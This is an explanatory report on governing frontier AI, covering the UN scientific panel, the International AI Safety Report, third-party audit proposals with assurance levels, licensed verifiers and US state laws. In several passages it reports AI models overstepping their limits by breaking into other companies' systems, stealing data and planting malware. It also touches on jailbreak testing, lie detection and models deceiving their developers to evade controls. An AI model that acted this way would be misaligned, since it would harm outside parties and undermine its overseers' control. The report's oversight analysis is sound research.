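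The panel may publish thematic briefs on urgent subjects in addition to its annual report. The UN General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review that starts in 2027.

### What the panel found about self-assessment

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The members wrote that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that the developers set those thresholds themselves. No standard test or outside check confirms that a threshold is sensible or that a model falls below it.

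The companies under evaluation design most of the testing methods, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Medicines and aircraft have to pass independent assessment. The United Nations panel concluded that without something comparable for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Even the government institutes that test models before release mostly need the developers' agreement to do so.

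These findings are more credible because of who signed the report. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and might have been expected to resist such language. But the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so those four may not have agreed with this one.

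The sources behind the findings are also less varied than they may seem. For the sentence about goodwill, the panel cites only the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on that report. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak confirmation. The finding about thresholds is easier to verify because anyone can read the safety frameworks in which developers set them.

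The need for agreement among 40 people can also weaken the wording. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", because it leaves out the people who design and train them. He fears that governments will copy the definition and overlook who is responsible. His criticism applies less to the rest of the text, where the panel wrote that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

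### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second and latest edition in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

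More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Specialists read the early drafts. Senior scientists, civil society groups, companies and an international advisory panel then commented on a full draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, and the countries listed include China but not the United States.

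Companies that review a draft can correct mistakes, but they can also press for softer wording. As a safeguard, the writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio takes final responsibility. Like the UN panel, the writers make no policy recommendations.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It also reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage risk remained voluntary.

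| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Benefits, risks and social effects of non-military AI | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Schedule | Yearly report, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly report, with occasional updates |
| Control of the text | The 40 members | The writing team, under its chair |
| Political backing | General Assembly resolution; 117 votes for the members, with the US opposed | Mandate from the 2023 summit; more than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers |

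The two work at similar speeds, and both are far faster than the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years. But they still struggle to keep up with AI progress. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By July, the UN panel expected that agents would soon complete tasks that take days or weeks.

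The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel differ more clearly in scope and political backing. An official would find more detail about AI-assisted hacking in the report, but would need the UN panel to learn whether AI works in local languages or what it does for farmers. The panel also has a mandate from the UN, to which nearly every country belongs, and a government that helped create the panel will find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as the product of a British project.

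### One assessment or two?

Researchers were discussing how to divide this work before the UN panel existed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University. They argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted, because the aims conflict. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. Covering the benefits of AI keeps more governments interested but takes attention away from the most dangerous systems. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but companies often hold the newest information.

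They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, and governments would help to write it, as they do on the climate panel. The slow negotiation would serve a purpose, since officials who have argued over a text are more likely to accept and use it. Independent academics would write the other report, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. Governments might approve the questions it covered but would not control its findings. Shared advisers and joint events could connect the two reports, but neither would have to wait for the other or match its conclusions.

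The faster report would also need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered a network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a body of scientific organisations. The institutes and the OECD leave out much of the world and would find it hard to include China as an equal. The council has wider membership but less secure funding. Eighteen months later, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by Bengio, were still running the secretariat.

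The Carnegie proposal also suggests a way to get evidence that companies hold privately. A trusted intermediary would collect test results and usage data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive details and pass the rest to the scientists. Reporting duties, or legal protection for companies that share information, could encourage them to supply accurate data. This would give a panel better evidence, but it relies on the intermediary having the access that the panel lacks.

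During negotiations over the UN's scientific panel on AI, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel and richer countries opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise: a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write an annual report, and a council of 40 countries would approve it. Any country could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds majority. The General Assembly instead appointed 40 individuals and gave governments no vote on the text.

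As a result, there are now two roughly annual reports by independent experts, and no process in which governments negotiate the findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining much political support. The first UN report bears out only part of that warning, because it covers topics from farming to child safety but is blunt in its findings about developers. Its political support is harder to judge. A large majority of the countries that voted approved the panel's members, but 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote, and the United States, which has the most leading developers, voted no. A negotiated text might not have changed the US position, since the US government objected to any UN work on this subject.

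### How to judge and combine the evidence

Whoever writes the reports needs a way to decide which evidence to trust. In July 2025, 20 computer scientists and policy scholars, most of them at American universities, proposed how governments should do this. They distinguished certifying evidence, which means deciding whether a finding is credible, from synthesising it, which means weighing credible findings that may conflict. Several of them later worked on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

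Medicine has formal tools for rating evidence. Under a system called GRADE, reviewers usually start by rating randomised trials high and observational studies low, then adjust for problems such as bias or inconsistent results. AI has no equivalent, and peer review is a poor substitute because researchers publish much important work outside journals. The *International AI Safety Report* relies on its writers' judgement of whether a source is original and influential, and whether it is open about its methods, its limits and opposing views. This lets the report use recent work, but two competent teams could judge the same source differently.

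What counts as evidence also depends on the field. Health officials favour trials, while economic officials also accept forecasts from theoretical models. AI policymakers will need both, because nobody can test catastrophic risks in a trial. The scholars recommend concentrating on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. A chatbot's instructions may be alarming, but the marginal risk is small if anyone could find them with a search engine in a minute.

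How much risk AI appears to add depends on what it is compared with. The scholars compare it with older technologies such as search engines. Anthropic's safety policy also allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risks from other companies' AI systems. If every developer used its rivals as the baseline, the total danger could keep rising without any company recording a significant increase. An international panel is well placed to notice this because it looks at all the companies together.

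The scholars drew on the first *International AI Safety Report* to list scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI already causes. They found only partial evidence for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs. Such lists need regular revision. By February 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyber operations.

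### Does asking for evidence delay action?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating can become a way to avoid regulating. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubts about the harm from smoking. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports had anticipated severe damage. A panel could unintentionally help an industry avoid regulation, because every honest assessment lists open questions, and opponents of a law can always propose waiting for next year's edition. Casper also helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so he evidently does not think that assessing the evidence is a mistake.

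Guterres answered the worry when the UN panel published its report. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. That was a politician's advice, however. The panel can describe the consequences of waiting, but it may not prescribe policy.

The history of tobacco regulation offers some support for scientific panels. In 1964, an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Manufactured doubt works best when the public has no trusted summary of the evidence, and the committee supplied one. But even this clear finding did not guarantee a strong law. The following year, Congress required warning labels with mild wording and barred states from requiring stronger ones.

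Another reply is that governments can adopt policies that produce evidence. The 20 scholars want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm afterwards. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, since many developers' terms of service allow the company to ban them for it. These measures make sense even if the risks turn out to be small, because a government would need them to find that out. They are less useful against a danger that shows no clear sign until it causes a disaster.

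Governments could agree in advance on how to respond to dangers of that kind. The scholars point to "if-then" rules in other fields, which tie a specific finding to a specific action. A legislature might decide, for example, that if tests show a model giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon, its developer must restrict access until safeguards pass an outside check. People who disagree about whether this will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers' safety frameworks work similarly, but under these rules a public authority would choose the threshold and the response.

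An if-then rule is useful only if someone can tell when its condition has been met, which requires new tests as well as summaries of old ones. Guterres asked for more than a panel at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him complaining that governments too often "are playing catch-up". According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged them to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems.

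## The case for outside auditors with access to company information

Scientific panels work mostly from published research, so they cannot check information that developers don't publish. Supporters of third-party audits want qualified outsiders to examine companies' confidential systems and records. The auditors would publish a conclusion that customers, insurers and governments could use without seeing the confidential material themselves.

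### Why not just publish more?

Brundage and colleagues agree that developers should disclose more than they do, but give two reasons why disclosure is not enough. Some details should stay secret because they would help a rival copy a product or a criminal get past its safeguards. Much of the rest means little to non-experts. The public can learn almost nothing from a test score, for example, unless someone knows how hard the testers tried and whether they tested the version now on sale. Companies already handle this problem in other areas by opening their books to accountants and their networks to penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission.

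Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the argument. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had hacked three other firms months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered any of this if the companies had kept quiet.

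Anthropic had missed the break-ins, so an outside auditor who read only the company's reports would have missed them too. To find them, an auditor would have needed access to the logs and a reason to search them.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues contains the fullest plan for such access. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI systems helped write it. They know current practice from their own work, but some of their employers would benefit from a larger market for audits.

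The paper defines frontier AI auditing as two jobs. Auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They do both with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The work covers four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** people use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or other crimes.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** a system does serious harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting critical files.
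- **Information security:** someone steals model weights or customers' data, or tampers with a model.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm grows out of how people interact with AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot or a chatbot encourages self-harm.

The paper compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The list covered every case except those that didn't involve a frontier system or didn't do very serious damage. The paper deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because the list is limited to risks that an auditor can trace to one company's conduct. Even so, the list is broader than most existing rules. According to the paper, the California and New York laws on frontier AI do not cover the social category at all.

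### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can assess one model correctly but still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

1. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one. An internal tool with wider permissions than the public product may be far riskier.
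2. The company changes the system after the audit. The same model can become more dangerous when it gains a new tool or when engineers relax a filter.
3. Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help a user who splits the task across several.
4. The company protects its product well and its secrets badly. Customers may face strict log-in checks while the servers that store the model weights stand comparatively exposed.

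The paper therefore recommends that auditors study models together with their surrounding software, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware records could reveal unexplained chip use, which might point to a model the auditor wasn't told about. Knowing who wrote a risk assessment, and under what pressure, helps the auditor decide how much to trust it. The break-ins of 2026 fit this reasoning because they began in test environments that an audit of the public chatbot would not have covered.

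Covering all four kinds of risk and auditing the whole organisation are two of the paper's eight design principles. Another is that every audit should state its level of assurance, meaning how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The remaining five concern how auditors work:

- **Access:** Auditors see whatever the question requires, including versions of a model without safeguards, internal risk assessments and meeting notes, under strict security. If a company refuses without good reason, they draw a negative conclusion.
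- **Continuous monitoring:** A conclusion lapses when the facts behind it change. Governance may need a review once or twice a year, a new release needs its own review, and software should watch for daily changes.
- **Independent experts:** Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company, and cooling-off periods apply in both directions. Whether the company can safely pay the auditor is a separate dispute.
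- **Rigour:** Auditors choose their own tests, decide beforehand what would count as passing, and keep records that let another auditor repeat the work.
- **Clarity:** The company's board receives the full report. The public receives a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The costs below are the authors' loose estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

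| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, with early pilots complete |
| 2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

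**Level 1** concentrates on one system. The auditor sends it questions with some filters switched off, studies the answers, and can compare several versions. The company provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, written statements and interviews with a few key staff. The auditor has to trust that the statements are true and that the company has disclosed every system that matters. This supports a narrow conclusion, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, though a more skilled tester might find some. By the paper's own account, some professions would not call this work an audit.

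**Level 2** relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The company provides a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents and its unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can reveal that the company was careless or reported only its best results. The auditor might conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. That conclusion assumes that the unsampled parts of the company resemble the sampled ones and that nobody is carrying out a sophisticated deception.

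Level 3 gives auditors full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision, over several years. They can read internal messages about safety, watch major decisions as they happen and account for the company's use of computing power. Someone other than the company must pay them. They could report that the company had carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size. That finding would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

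**Level 4** borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise inspections, examine tamper-evident records and take apart sample chips to look for sabotage. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computers. The auditors would still have to assume that no wholly unknown tricks were in use and that well-studied cryptography had no flaws, but little else. They could confirm that a company had kept to a restriction even if it had tried to evade it. This level is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and governments would probably have to take part.

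Only level 1 was feasible when the paper appeared. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, and it treats levels 3 and 4 as research projects. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 did not commit to a particular level, judging by the list of commitments that Stan reproduces. A level 1 audit would satisfy the pledge, and a weaker audit might too.

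### An example: are the model weights secure?

Suppose a developer claims its model weights are secure. The claim matters because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

At level 1, the auditor would read the security policy, interview the person responsible for it and get a written statement about who can access the weights. Questioning the model would add almost nothing, since its answers reveal little about the servers that store it. If the documents were consistent, the auditor could report that the company had described suitable controls and that no glaring gap had appeared, but would have to trust that the controls were actually in place.

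At level 2, the auditor would check whether the controls are in operation. A specialist firm could try to break into some of the systems that hold the weights. The auditor could compare the list of authorised staff with login records, and ask about earlier thefts or near misses. The auditor might learn from interviews that a research team keeps a copy of the weights on less protected machines, or that there is another copy in a customer's data centre.

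A good audit result would support the claim that the controls worked as described wherever the auditor looked, but it would not rule out an undisclosed copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues say that even much deeper audits would struggle to exclude small acts such as an employee carrying weights out on a USB stick. They also note that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

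### How outside assessors work today

Existing assessors are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI systems, at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. METR has come closest to auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it. They count its review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first level 1 audits. In another review, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

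Most assessors see much less. A private contract, negotiated case by case, usually sets what they may examine, how long they have and what they may publish. As of January 2026, most could only use a model as a customer would. The few who got access before launch rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. Some found that the developer had updated the model during the test, which invalidated earlier results. Developers often declined to promise not to train on the assessors' questions, although such training can make later results meaningless. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

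Assessors also depend on companies for future access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose founders include METR, publishes an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even the field's own standard cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage.

The outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how much a company can control such an inquiry, even after a serious failure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and kept to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The visit was also shorter than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect for level 1.

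In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). More than 100 researchers and other specialists welcomed the idea in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), provided that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the company. Within a month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn far more than an outside tester, but the public gains little if the company decides what the evaluator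 may report.

### How much does an auditor need to see?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who cannot look inside a model can compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied what each one received.

How much it helped to see inside a model depended on the auditor's task. In the first task, the auditor estimated whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Across 1,650 small models, extra questions and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, and access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. In the third, the auditor had to spot lies by four large language models. A limited view of the internal calculations gave most of the benefit,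 and seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

Companies and auditors could use these findings to negotiate access. A company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries for a fairness audit, but extra queries would be a poor substitute when the auditor suspects manipulation. The first two experiments used models far simpler than a frontier system, so the number of queries needed to make up for limited access will probably differ. Tests of frontier models also have deeper problems that no amount of access would solve.

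### Licensed private verifiers

Contracts between a company and its assessor leave the company in a strong position. One proposed remedy is for governments to license private auditors, usually called independent verification organisations. Fathom, a think tank led by Andrew Freedman, has promoted the idea. Officials would specify the results they want, such as protection for children or control over a system, and licensed firms would compete to develop the best tests for them. Supporters expect private firms to update their tests faster than an agency could.

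Companies would need a reason to take part. At a February 2026 panel summarised in dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Fathom's Shana Mansbach said verification could help a company show in court that it had taken proper care, make it easier to insure, and reassure customers as a product-safety mark does. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese specialist in AI law, added that governments could insist on verified systems when they buy AI. He doubted that executives would volunteer without a clear financial benefit.

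American legislators have moved quickly, though in different directions. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills.

| Measure | Status | Who approves auditors | Who must have an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | State agency, for a pilot of up to five verifiers | Nobody; verified companies gain supporting evidence for civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 |
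| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State agency | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Commerce Department's AI centre | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

The federal proposals would both license auditors and require developers to be audited. None of the three states does both. Illinois requires audits without setting up a licensing system, while California will approve verifiers that developers don't have to hire.

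Who licenses the auditors also matters. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If politicians could influence who received a licence, auditors might have to please the government as well as their clients.

Kalkar and colleagues support licensing but want firmer rules on access. Before testing, the verifier would record the question, the version of the system and the evidence required. If a company refused to provide something, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the verifier could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not pass by withholding records. Each finding would apply only to the version and use the verifier had examined.

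They also object that most current plans concentrate on catastrophic risks from a handful of developers. For instance, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants needs to know whether it works fairly in its own office, which an audit of the developer may not reveal. Brundage and colleagues accept that such uses need their own checks, but they start with developers because an improvement at a developer reaches every product built on its model.

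### Who would audit the auditors?

A licence is of little use unless someone inspects the licensed firm's work. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere.

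The AI version would write standards for auditors and inspect their work, perhaps by asking a second team to repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation. A government would approve the standards, which would give them public authority. As a non-profit outside the civil service, the body could compete for technical staff by paying more than government salaries. To make capture harder, the proposal includes varied sources of funding, several governments with a say over the board, and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

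Legislation could take years. The paper recommends that, until then, philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies pay for public reviews of audit quality. These reviews would put some pressure on weak auditors but could not stop them from working.

The proposal would also protect auditors who follow good practice from some lawsuits, since a small firm could hardly afford to fight a developer whose share price had fallen after a critical report. The draft Great American AI Act goes further by shielding verifiers from every suit except those over wilful misconduct. Careless verifiers would apparently face little risk of liability, so strict inspection of their work would be more important.

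### Box-ticking, scarce auditors and leaks

Critics of auditing worry that it will turn into box-ticking. Once companies know what an auditor will measure, they can improve their results without reducing the danger. Standards bodies also often take years to revise their standards, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues answer that the rules should set the goals of an audit and leave the methods open. Auditors would attack systems creatively, as penetration testers do, and follow up unexpected problems. This is sensible, but it makes results harder to compare and relies on the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues also concede that inspectors in accounting have repeatedly found auditors following procedures at the risk of missing larger problems, so supervision can expose box-ticking without ending it.

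The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. The paper estimates that the specialist groups and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. It suggests that large accounting and security firms could work with the specialists, university researchers could train as auditors, and software could take over routine checks. In its view, this would allow broad coverage at the lower levels, but not immediate coverage at the highest.

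Evaluators' independence is a concern, as well as their numbers. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also faced attacks over close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Recruiting from universities and other industries would help with both problems, but newcomers need time to learn how frontier systems work.

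Companies object mainly that auditors could leak their secrets. An auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them, and anyone who holds model weights becomes a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work on monitored computers at the company's premises, see only the information they need and face legal penalties for a breach. Companies negotiating a merger already take similar precautions. These measures seem adequate for level 1 and much of level 2, where auditors can do most of their work without taking sensitive material away.

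Deeper audits would need better technology. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. A cryptographic method can also let a company prove a fact about its data without revealing the data, but it still takes too much computing power to be practical at scale. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to begin level 3 trials anyway, using background checks and close supervision of auditors until the technology is ready.

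## The case for public bodies with legal powers

An outside auditor depends on a company's consent. If a developer dislikes an auditor's terms, it can hire a different auditor or none at all, and in most places this is legal. Supporters of public oversight want a body that can demand a company's records, fine it for lying about them and keep a dangerous model off the market.

### What can only a public body do?

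"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. One argument for this view is that a public authority with the right powers can ask developers for information before anyone is harmed, and can put the same questions to all of them. Someone who sues a developer can sometimes obtain its documents through the courts, but usually only after suffering harm.

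A public body can also make it expensive to break a rule. Customers can leave and insurers can raise their prices, but neither has much reason to act when the harm falls on strangers.

The argument about voters is that a body answerable to them should decide how much danger is acceptable. Tests may show that a new model slightly raises the chance of a serious cyberattack, but they can't show whether its benefits justify that risk. A developer's executives have a financial stake in the decision, and an auditor has no mandate to decide for the public. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress already made the mistake of letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. Elections control regulators only loosely, since few people choose a candidate for their views on AI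 testing, but legislators can also change a regulator's powers and courts can overturn its decisions.

Existing public bodies differ greatly in strength. Some can only test a model by agreement, while others can demand information or block a release.

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that developers agree to share. The British institute is part of a government department, and no statute gives it authority over developers.

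CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department and is in much the same position. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the department renamed it and changed its mission without a vote in Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would formally establish the centre and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Until such a bill passes, a Commerce Secretary can change the centre at will.

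When testing is voluntary, companies can bargain over how long it lasts. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which officials can examine a developer's strongest models for up to 30 days before launch. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had pushed for 14.

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic launched in 2026, provides an example of agreed testing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

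Agreement makes this work easier. A developer's engineers are more likely to help testers they invited, and the two sides avoid months of litigation over access. But an agreement provides no way to settle a serious dispute about whether a model is safe. The US government had such a dispute with Anthropic soon after Fable's launch and used a different power.

### Demanding information in California and New York

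California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explained. Most of its duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Besides the safety framework, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Without that duty, officials might not know that some of these models exist.

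The law requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but not to hire any or undergo an outside audit.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident usually counts only if someone was hurt or killed, or if the harm was catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's systems and stole data.

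Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) agree that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims, and the results inform later laws.

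SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. The emergency office reviews the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no right to inspect a company's records or test a model. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), so a fine of that size would hurt the company mainly through bad publicity.

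However, the attorney general can also issue investigative subpoenas, a power much older than SB 53. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued less than seven weeks later. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court has yet to rule on the accusations.

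OpenAI was able to limit what the three outside researchers who investigated the same break-in could ask and publish. A company can challenge a subpoena, but a judge rules on the challenge. The state's lawyers may understand less of what they obtain than those researchers would have, so they will probably need technical help.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then approved amendments in March 2026 that limited it to fewer developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will open on the same date. It will have the power to make rules, and companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. California gave its emergency office rule-making power only for a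 narrow purpose, so New York's office may be better able to fix gaps in the law.

New York does not require outside audits either, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. The state's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

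Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). At the end of 2026, therefore, none of the three states' frontier AI laws requires a developer to undergo an audit.

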